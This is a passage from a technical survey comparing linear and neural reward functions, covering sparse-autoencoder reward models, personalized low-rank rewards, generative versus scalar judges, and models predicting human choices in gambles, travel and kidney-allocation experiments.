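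The team then had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers, and asked Claude 2 to compare the pick with a random answer from the same batch. On HH-RLHF prompts, the 14-weight reward's picks won 74% of the time, compared with 59% for an ordinary reward model built on the same language model, Flan-T5-XL. On StackExchange questions, the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When GPT-3.5 supplied the scores, the 14-weight reward's picks won 81% of the time on HH-RLHF and 67% on StackExchange.

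So the linear version didn't lose quality in this test, though it was compared with a 3-billion-weight model trained on little data. It takes more compute to run, since each answer needs 13 separate scores. It is also only partly transparent, because a person can see that factuality has a large weight, but the factuality score comes from a neural network and may be wrong.

### Linear weights on sparse features

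A sparse autoencoder finds candidate qualities without a designer having to list them. It converts a hidden state into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and can approximately rebuild the hidden state from them. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable topic or property.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) build a reward model called SARM on such features in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. SARM takes the hidden state from the middle of Llama 3 8B, turns it into 65,536 features, keeps the 192 most active, and adds them up with learned weights, so explaining a score means looking at no more than 192 terms. The autoencoder stays frozen, but training on the comparisons also changes the layers below it. SARM is therefore a neural reward with a readable last step, and linear theory doesn't cover it.

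GPT-4o described the features based on texts that activate them. One feature for harmful advice has a negative weight, as it should. Another, described as derogatory or offensive, also responds to a mild joke about tourists in a bar and to advice about using aliases. These descriptions help people find features worth checking, but a feature may also respond to content that its description doesn't cover.

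Developers can also adjust the weights directly, whereas an ordinary head has no single weight for safety. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature, good answers to safety questions received higher rewards and the rewards of other answers barely changed.

On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, SARM scored 73.6, Skywork 71.8 and ArmoRM 66.5. SARM trailed Skywork by 2.9 points on safety and 1.2 on factuality. About two-thirds of its overall lead came from the category for questions with several equally good answers.

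Replacing SARM's autoencoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowered its score to 68.4, so the pre-trained sparse features worked better than an untrained layer. The study doesn't report results for an ordinary linear head on the same middle layer, which would show whether sparse features raise or lower accuracy compared with the original hidden state.

Developers who want to keep scoring answers with the original reward model can use an autoencoder only to inspect it. *SAFER* (2025) applies an autoencoder to a trained reward model to find safety-related features, then uses those features to detect or remove misleading training pairs.

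### What one reward learns when people disagree

All the rewards so far give an answer the same score no matter who reads it. Siththaranjan and colleagues study the result of training such a reward on choices that depend on information missing from its input, such as who made the choice. They call this information hidden context.

Suppose people compare every pair of answers equally often, and the reward may take any value for each answer. At the best Bradley–Terry fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number:

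$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b P(a \succ b).$$

The left side rises with r(a), so the reward ranks answers by their Borda scores, the share of random opponents each one beats. The best fit in an earlier example therefore ranked B above A, because B won 64% of its comparisons on average and A won 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Some students would benefit greatly from information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, but most are well-off and would rather read something else. Suppose 80% lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Students gain 1.2 on average, but the answer with the information wins only 20% of comparisons, so its learned reward is about 1.4 below the alternative's.

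More data wouldn't help, because every student would make the same choices if the poorer students gained 2 instead of 10, even though the average would then be a loss of 0.4. The paper proves that no method can always rank options by average value from such comparisons. A larger network can't overcome this, because the text doesn't contain the missing information.

A linear reward can't always reproduce the Borda ranking either. It has too few weights to match every answer's number of wins, so it matches only the sum of wins weighted by each feature.

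Mixing different labelling instructions has a similar effect. In HH-RLHF, some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. On "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, and one trained only on harmlessness did so 4% of the time. The harmlessness reward was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with 49.5% accuracy. A reward trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time and judged helpfulness with 68.2% accuracy.

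As a partial remedy, the team had the network predict a range of possible rewards for each answer. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range, the first percentile, penalizes answers that people may strongly disagree about. In one version, this lowered the jailbreak rate to 13%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

### A few weights for each person

If the learner knows who made each choice, it can model disagreement directly. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give person h the reward

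$$r_h(x,y) = w_h^\top \phi_\theta(x,y).$$

A language model learns the features φ and a short list of weights w for each person from everyone's choices. For a new user, φ stays frozen and only w is fitted to that user's comparisons. Fitting w is ordinary logistic regression, so it is convex even though learning φ was not.

According to the theory behind the method, the error bound for a fixed group of annotators doesn't fall to zero however many comparisons each person makes, because people outside the group may have different tastes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different person. But the method wouldn't work with only one comparison per person, because it needs several choices by the same person to learn how preferences vary.

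The main test used 500 simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The method wasn't given these properties. With 32 learned features and 10 comparisons per new user, it predicted about 70% of choices. It adapted well with 30 comparisons, and more comparisons helped only slightly. A second test used existing reward models as the users, with 50 comparisons for each new user. The method matched or beat a single pooled reward in most cases.

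Refitting only the last layer of a pooled reward model for each user gave no improvement in the first test. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing between users can't capture how people differ. But the refitted layer had far more weights than the 10 comparisons could determine, so too little data could also explain the failure.

The second explanation gains support from Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, who did personalize frozen features from a pooled reward model. Their reward for person i is

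$$r_i(x,y) = w_i^\top A\,e(x,y),$$

where e holds 4,096 frozen features and A combines them into a small number of basic rewards. Each person's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Because both steps are linear, everyone has a linear head on the same features, but a new user has to supply only enough information to choose among a few heads and their mixtures. This is a low-rank model: many people's rewards are mixtures of a few common ones.

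The table compares this method with a single linear head shared by all users. The PRISM dataset contains ratings of chatbot answers by people from 75 countries, Reddit TLDR contains choices between summaries, and PersonalLLM uses simulated users.

| Data | New users | Comparisons per new user | Pooled linear head | Low-rank reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 643 | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit TLDR | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
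| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

The Reddit figures use 150 comparisons from each of the original users to learn the basic rewards. With 100 comparisons per user, the pooled head fell to 60.0%, but the low-rank reward fell only to 66.2%.

The 10-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for four comparisons per person. The pooled head had to learn 4,096 weights from about 2,500 comparisons, so part of the gain may come from how well each method used limited data. Giving every new user the average weights from the original group would separate that effect from personalization, but Bose and colleagues don't report this test.

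### Scores or written judgements?

A generative reward model writes out which answer is better, often with reasons, instead of calculating a score with a linear head, as a scalar model does. *RRC* (2026) reports that generative models rank answers much better than scalar ones trained on the same data, but that this advantage nearly disappears when the models supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

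The difficulty is turning a judgement into a number. Developers usually use the probability that the model names a particular answer as the winner. This probability can be 99% whether the answer is slightly or vastly better, so it measures the size of the difference poorly. *RRC* therefore builds its rewards from rankings of the answers.

Scalar models remain competitive with generative ones on benchmarks. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, the best scalar model has 8 billion weights, while the best generative model has 235 billion.

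| Measure on RMGAP | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | Qwen3-235B (generative) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 69.97% | 69.77% |
| Accuracy at picking the best answer | 49.16% | 49.27% |
| Ranking consistency | 57.95% | 16.34% |

The larger model was a general chatbot instructed to rank answers, not a specially trained judge, so the comparison understates what generative models can do. In another comparison, from *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), an older Skywork scalar model had the best result of any open model on only one of five benchmarks.

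Much of the recent progress in scalar models has come without any change to the linear head. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports scores for an older and a newer 8-billion-weight Skywork model. On RewardBench, the score rose only from 93.1 to 93.7. On RM-Bench, which tests small differences in content and resistance to stylistic bias, it rose from 72.1 to 82.6. On JudgeBench, which covers difficult tasks with objective answers, it rose from 62.9 to 73.4. Both models compute the reward as a weighted sum of their final features, so the improvement came from better features, better training data or both.

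A scalar score is still the main form of reward for training language models, since reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer and a linear head provides one without generating text. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* combines scalar scores for fast judgements and written reasoning for slower ones in a single model.

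## Which reward representation best predicts human decisions?

When people make their own choices, nobody knows the true reward, so researchers judge a model by how well it predicts choices that weren't used to fit it. The largest datasets record choices between gambles. On these, neural networks trained on thousands of problems predict far better than a weighted sum of the raw numbers, but psychological theories predict better than networks when there are only a few hundred problems.

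A neural model can predict decisions better than a linear one because an option's score is nonlinear in its features, because the score depends on the other option, or because people differ. Only nonlinearity is a reason to replace a linear reward with a neural one. If an option's score depends on the alternative, no single reward function fits, whatever its form. If people differ, giving each person their own linear weights may be enough.

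### Gambles with little data

A weighted sum of a gamble's payoffs and probabilities makes a poor reward function, because the average payout depends on each payoff multiplied by its probability. Raising the chance of winning by 10 percentage points adds $10 to the average payout if the prize is $100, but only 10 cents if the prize is $1.

Psychological theories include this product. One of the most successful, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), starts from the difference between the two gambles' expected values. It then adds four tendencies: people fear the worst outcome, treat all outcomes as equally likely, care whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, and avoid the gamble they are more likely to regret.

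*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on CPC18, an open competition to predict how many people would choose each of two gambles. Teams trained their models on 210 problems, and the organizers tested the 20 entries on 60 new ones. An entry's score was the number of people whose average choice would predict another person's choice as well as the entry did. The winner, a set of boosted trees that used the predictions and components of the psychological model BEAST as features, scored 23.7. The best purely psychological model came second with 22.7. The only entry without psychological theory scored 15.2 and came 16th.

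Machine learning added little to the theory in this competition. The winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with BEAST's, and 14 entries did not predict significantly worse than the winner.

A network can also learn first from a theory's predictions. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, used BEAST to predict choices in about 100,000 invented problems and trained a network to reproduce those predictions. They then trained the network on a small set of human choices, in very small steps so that it kept most of what it had learned. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted share of people choosing an option in an earlier competition, CPC15.

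| Model | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the raw description of the gambles | 27.2 |
| Random forest trained on the raw description | 24.8 |
| BEAST | 9.9 |
| Best earlier combination of BEAST and machine learning | 8.4 |
| Network pre-trained on BEAST | 7.3 |

The gap between the first two rows and the rest is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the last three is less certain. When Bourgin and colleagues drew random samples of 210 problems from a larger dataset, BEAST's measured error varied widely between samples.

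### Ten thousand problems

The larger dataset is choices13k, which Bourgin and colleagues collected online. It contains 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems, with an average of 16 people per problem. On problems held out from training, linear regression had a typical error of 20.0 percentage points, a random forest 11.9 and the best neural network 9.5.

Pre-training hardly mattered with this much data. After 104 training problems, the typical error was 19.7 points for a network that started from random weights and 12.6 for one pre-trained on BEAST. After about 10,400 problems, both had an error of 9.7. Most of the advantage from pre-training had gone by 2,600 problems, so enough human choices can replace the theory. This resembles the crossover between linear and neural rewards.

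The ranking of two psychological theories also depended on the size of the dataset. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, transforms both payoffs and probabilities before combining them. A later version, cumulative prospect theory, ranks outcomes by size when it weights their probabilities. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) found that the later version predicted decisions better than the original when the dataset was as small as those in earlier research, but slightly worse with thousands of problems. Its popularity may therefore owe something to the small size of earlier experiments.

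Peterson and colleagues also found that BEAST, the best model with little data, fell behind their best network as the data grew. But theory can still be useful as part of a machine-learning model. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, report that BEAST-GB, the boosted-tree model that won CPC18, predicts more accurately than networks trained on extensive data. It also predicts well in experiments unlike those in its training data. Pre-training only sets a network's starting weights, which later training can overwrite, whereas BEAST-GB always has the theory's predictions among its inputs. This may be why the theory still helped BEAST-GB with large datasets.

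The theory's advantage also depends on how the options are presented. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), people chose between gambles described in words, such as one that is consistent but can't pay much. Some models incorporated BEAST through pre-training on 20,000 synthetic problems and BEAST-inspired features, but models without behavioural theory predicted these choices better. BEAST calculates with payoffs and probabilities, which a verbal description may not include.

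### Does each gamble have its own score?

Peterson and colleagues compared models with fewer and fewer restrictions on 9,831 problems, using about 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The most restricted of their neural models is expected utility, in which gamble A has the reward

$$r(A) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of payoff $x_i$. A network learns the curve u, which shows how much each sum of money is worth. This is still a linear reward if we take the probabilities of the different payoffs as features and their utilities as weights. In prospect theory, a second learned curve π replaces $p_i$ with π($p_i$), so the reward is no longer linear in the probabilities.

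The next model replaces the formula with a network that scores all of a gamble's payoffs and probabilities together. It still scores each gamble separately and uses the Bradley–Terry rule, so it is an ordinary neural reward. The least restricted model is a network that takes both gambles as input and directly predicts the probability of choosing A. The table shows how often some of these models correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose.

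| Model | What a gamble's value can depend on | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | Its own payoffs, averaged by probability | 81.4% |
| Neural prospect theory | Its own payoffs and bent probabilities | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | A few standard curves, chosen by looking at both gambles | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | Everything about both gambles | 84.8% |

Nonlinear scores improved predictions of human decisions. Moving from prospect theory to the ordinary neural reward reduced the error by more than moving from expected utility to prospect theory had. The largest improvement came from giving the network both gambles at once, so the best model was not a latent reward function, which scores each gamble separately.

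Peterson and colleagues then found that letting a payoff's utility depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble improved predictions only slightly. Letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles helped much more, and adding the probabilities of both gambles gave a further small gain.

The mixture-of-theories model keeps most of this improvement in prediction and is easier to interpret. It has two utility curves, one of which weighs losses more heavily than gains, and two probability curves, one of which exaggerates small probabilities. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how the curves are mixed. If one gamble is better than the other in every outcome, the model instead predicts a fixed probability of choosing the better one. It needed less data than the unrestricted network to reach the same error.

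### Why one score can fail

Obvious choices are one reason for the difference. Suppose 95% of people choose $11 over $10, and people split evenly between $10 and a 50% chance of $24. The even split means that Bradley–Terry gives $10 and the gamble the same score, so it predicts that 95% of people would also choose $11 over the gamble. But one extra dollar would probably change few people's minds about the gamble. People find it easy to compare $11 with $10, and a single score per option can't represent how easy a comparison is.

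These people may still have a consistent ranking in which $11 comes first. With the regret tendency in BEAST, even the ranking can fail. Consider three independent gambles:

- X pays $3 with a probability of 60% and otherwise nothing.
- Y pays $2 for certain.
- Z pays $4 with a probability of 40% and otherwise $1.

Gamble X pays more than gamble Y 60% of the time, Y pays more than gamble Z 60% of the time, and Z pays more than X 64% of the time. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so giving each gamble a single score can't rank all three pairs correctly. BEAST's predictions also depend on expected value, so they won't always form such a cycle.

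The results from choices13k don't show how common cycles are. Peterson and colleagues found two main kinds of problem that standard theories predicted badly. In the first, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and predicting these choices requires only a better model of how easy a comparison is. In the second, people chose between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble.

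Some of the effect may also come from online participants who weren't paying attention. According to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, when one gamble was clearly better than the other, people in choices13k split more evenly between them than people in earlier experiments did. The study attributes this to more random choice in the online data. A network that sees both gambles can learn this pattern, but it may not hold for more careful participants.

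### Differences between people can look like context

Most of these models predict the share of people who choose each gamble. If people score the options differently, these shares can violate Bradley–Terry even when each person's scores are fixed.

In the earlier example of $10, $11 and a risky gamble, suppose half the participants prefer either certain sum to the gamble and the other half prefer the gamble to either sum. Suppose also that participants choose $11 in 95% of choices between $10 and $11. Each certain sum is then chosen over the gamble 50% of the time. A single score per option cannot fit these shares, but two scores per option, one for each group, fit them almost perfectly. A network given both options would therefore improve the prediction even though no person's score depends on context.

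To separate the two explanations, we need several choices by the same person. Peterson and colleagues adjusted their mixture of theories to individual participants and compared it with prospect theory adjusted in the same way. The mean squared error on new choices was 0.058 for the mixture and 0.063 for prospect theory (typical errors of about 24 and 25 percentage points). So the mixture kept a small advantage within individuals. We can't tell from this test how much of that advantage comes from context, because the mixture also had more curves to choose from. Each participant also faced only about 20 problems, which is little data for estimating a personal reward.

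### How predictable are people?

Even a perfect model would make errors on choices13k, because 16 people are a small sample. Suppose the true probability of choosing gamble A is 70%. If each person always repeats the same choice, the observed share varies around 70% with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{16}} \approx 11.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

People in the experiment chose in blocks of five trials. If all five choices were independent, the standard deviation would be 5.1 points. The lowest possible error in this example is therefore between 5 and 11.5 points, and the best network's error of 9.5 points is within that range. Linear regression's error of 20.0 points is well above it, so the linear model clearly fails to capture something that people do consistently.

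The unrestricted network's 84.8% accuracy should also be compared with the highest accuracy any model could reach. If 55% of people prefer A to B and 16 people choose once each, B will get more votes 26% of the time and tie with A 18% of the time. A perfect model would predict A, so it would often be counted as wrong. We can't say whether another model could reach 90% without knowing how many problems are this close.

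More participants per problem would lower this sampling error, but they wouldn't make an individual's next choice easier to predict. The limit on predicting individual choices depends on how often a person would choose differently if asked again.

### Language models that read a person's earlier choices

Some recent models predict individual choices from a written description of the experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. They kept the original weights fixed and trained additional weights equal to 0.15% of the original number. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments for which such models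 existed.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports the results for each experiment and adds smaller models with the same kind of training. The numbers below are the average logistic loss per choice, so lower is better.

| Experiment | Guessing | Psychological model | Llama without training on choices | Centaur | Small model (0.6 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
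| choices13k | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| CPC18 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Money now or later | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Products with expert ratings | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

A loss of 0.66 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 52%, and a loss of 0.43 to about 65%. Some of this large gap may be due to the extra information the language models had, rather than to an advantage of neural models. Their input included everything a person had chosen earlier in the session, while the psychological models used one set of parameters for everyone.

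A model that sees a person's earlier choices can predict later ones much better without a better reward function, or even any information about the gambles. Suppose 60% of people prefer gamble A to gamble B, and each person repeats their choice five times. Without information about the individual, the best prediction is a 60% chance of A for everyone, which gives an average log loss of 0.67 per choice. A model that sees each person's first choice can predict the other four perfectly, which reduces its average loss over all five to 0.13.

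How well a reward shared by everyone can predict choices depends on how much people agree. If 65% of people choose the more popular gamble in every problem, no shared reward can have a loss below 0.65. For a shared reward to reach Centaur's 0.43, about 85% of people would have to agree. Much of Centaur's lead on choices13k may therefore come from differences between people. Llama's result supports this, because it did much better than the psychological model on both sets of gambles without any training on the experiments.

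Oh and Gobet tested whether the trained models merely repeat patterns in earlier choices. They removed parts of the text in 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained. Without the instructions, 84% remained. When they also replaced the descriptions of the options and results with vague words, such as "some points", the models did worse than guessing, so the content of the options matters.

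But no version of this test kept the descriptions and removed the person's earlier choices, so it can't show how much those choices contribute. The models may also have done poorly on altered text because they never saw such text in training. A psychological model with parameters fitted to each person would be a fairer comparison for Centaur.

Oh and Gobet suggest using such language models to estimate how predictable people are. Eight of their models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, had average losses between 0.509 and 0.537 on new people in familiar experiments, and seemed to be approaching a limit. On 18 new experiments, the same models' losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did better. The researchers acknowledge that the limit could come from the training method instead of human consistency. The estimate is also untested for unfamiliar experiments.

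### A weighted sum that matched a language model

The product experiment in the table resembles an ordinary consumer choice. People chose between two products that four experts, some more reliable than others, had each rated positive or negative. The original study covered three strategies: counting positive ratings, following the most reliable expert whose ratings of the two products differ, and adding up the ratings with fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

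Binz and colleagues used language models to find a better formula. They first asked a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain people's choices. It proposed that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule didn't. In those cases, people chose a product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. This suggested a blend of the two strategies, with the reward

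$$r(x) = \beta\,\big[\sigma\,(1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1-\sigma)\,(1, 1, 1, 1)\big]\cdot x,$$

where x holds the four ratings, σ sets the blend for each person (it isn't the logistic function here), and β controls how consistent the person is.

This is a linear reward with weights that differ from person to person. If σ is 0.8, the weights are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. A product that only the best expert likes then scores 1, and one that only the two least reliable experts like scores 0.7. The fixed weights would reverse this ranking, with scores of 0.9 and 1.3.

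The formula scored 71.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters and is better when lower. Centaur, a language model with 70 billion weights, scored 72.5, and the tie-breaking rule scored 181.7. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple strategies instead of using a weighted sum. But that combination is itself a weighted sum, so the experiment rules out only the particular weights that the original study tried. With the right weights for each person, the linear reward matched Centaur.

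Following the best expert can also be written as a weighted sum here. With weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, each expert outweighs all the less reliable ones together, so the most reliable expert who rates the products differently decides the choice. This works because each rating has only two values. With ratings from 1 to 100, a large difference in the second expert's ratings could outweigh a small difference in the first expert's.

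The result comes from one experiment with fewer than 100 participants. The researchers also fitted the formula's two parameters to the same people whose choices they used to compare the models. The penalty for extra parameters only approximately corrects for this.

### Travel choices and the value of time

The linear models usually used to predict travel choices descend from McFadden's logit model. *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models* (2021) found that they were only 3–4 percentage points less accurate than the best machine-learning methods. The linear models also took much longer to compute, and became impractical with very large samples, many inputs or estimation by simulation. The study recommends deep networks, random forests and combinations of models as the starting point for predicting travel.

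Any of the three causes could explain the 3–4 points. A general classifier can take as inputs the features of the traveller and every mode of transport, so it can learn that a long wait matters more on a short trip, that a bus looks worse next to a fast train, or that richer travellers care less about fares. A plain logit model includes such effects only if its designer adds them.

Transport planners also use these models to put a price on time. Suppose the weights are −0.05 per minute and −0.2 per dollar. A minute is then worth

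$$\frac{-0.05}{-0.2} = \$0.25,$$

or $15 an hour. A planner can multiply this by the hours that a new railway would save and compare the result with its cost. The reward's unknown scale cancels in this ratio, so the price of time is identifiable if the data are varied enough.

A neural reward h has no single weight for time or cost. We can replace the weights with slopes and calculate

$$\frac{\partial h/\partial(\text{time})}{\partial h/\partial(\text{cost})}$$

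for each trip, but the result can be erratic. Suppose the slopes are −0.05 and −0.2 for 95% of trips, but in the other 5% the network is almost flat in cost, with a slope of −0.001. Those few trips have a value of time of $50 a minute and raise the average over all trips from $15 an hour to about $164. In a region where the network's output rises with cost, the value would even be negative. The median would still be $15, and good predictions don't guarantee sensible slopes, since a small wiggle in the reward can change its slope a great deal.

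However, a single price per minute may be wrong for many trips, as in the earlier example of being late for a flight, so using a neural reward doesn't always mean giving up a correct number.

Hybrid models try to keep the price and gain flexibility. Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi proposed one in 2020 with a reward of the form

$$r = \beta_1\,\text{time} + \beta_2\,\text{cost} + h(z),$$

where h is a network and z holds the other features. The price of time is still β₁/β₂. This works only if time and cost stay out of z. If the network also received the cost, it could add 0.1 per dollar while β₂ fell by 0.1, and every prediction would stay the same. In the example above, the price of time would change from $15 to $10 an hour without any change in the predicted choices.

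Another hybrid, by Han and colleagues, uses a network to set the weights for time and cost from the traveller's characteristics. Each traveller then has a linear reward, and the price they put on time can be read from the weights. This design can represent differences between people, but it can't represent a traveller whose tenth minute of waiting is worse than the first unless the designer adds a feature for that. ArmoRM similarly sets the weights of its named qualities from the prompt.

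### Rules in moral choices

Researchers have studied moral choices by asking who should receive a scarce kidney. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), people compared two patients described by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. A linear reward would give each of these features a weight.

People's own accounts of such decisions are more complicated. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with twenty members of the public about kidney allocation. Participants weighted the same features differently, used shortcuts to simplify the decision and sometimes changed their minds.

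One possible shortcut is a threshold. Suppose someone favours a patient who has at most three drinks a day over one who has more, and otherwise favours the younger patient. The table shows two decisions under this rule.

| First patient | Second patient | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Age 50, no drinks | Age 48, 2 drinks | Second, because both are within the limit and the second is younger |
| Age 60, 2 drinks | Age 50, 4 drinks | First, because only the first is within the limit |

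If a is the penalty per year of age and b is the penalty per daily drink, the first choice requires 2a > 2b, so a year must count for more than a drink. The second requires 2b > 10a, so a drink must count for more than five years. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, and negative weights would contradict the rule in other comparisons. A neural reward could learn the threshold, but so could a linear reward with an extra yes-or-no feature for more than three drinks a day.

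The interviews show that some people describe their reasoning in ways that a simple weighted sum doesn't capture, but they can't show how many choices a weighted sum would predict incorrectly. People may not always follow the rules they use to explain their choices, and a weighted sum can often predict the same choice as a rule.

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people judged whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. In 2020, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths used a neural network to find judgements that were predictable but that a simpler choice model predicted badly. They improved the simpler model by adding principles about how the two groups the car could save differed, such as in age or sex. As in the product experiment, the network helped the researchers find features that they could put into a readable formula. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur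 also predicted moral decisions well, without being trained on any.

The highest achievable accuracy may be lower for moral choices than for choices about money. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) notes that earlier studies found widespread disagreement and hesitation even in carefully controlled experiments. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks, and answers to controversial cases changed about 10–18% of the time. No model can predict these changes from the patients' features, because the features stayed the same.

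A forced choice also hides hesitation. Someone who can't decide between two patients still has to name one, and this answer looks the same in the data as a firm conviction. If the person answers at random, a reward fitted to enough repetitions will assign the two patients about equal values. This happens whether the person thinks the patients have equal claims or finds the claims impossible to compare.
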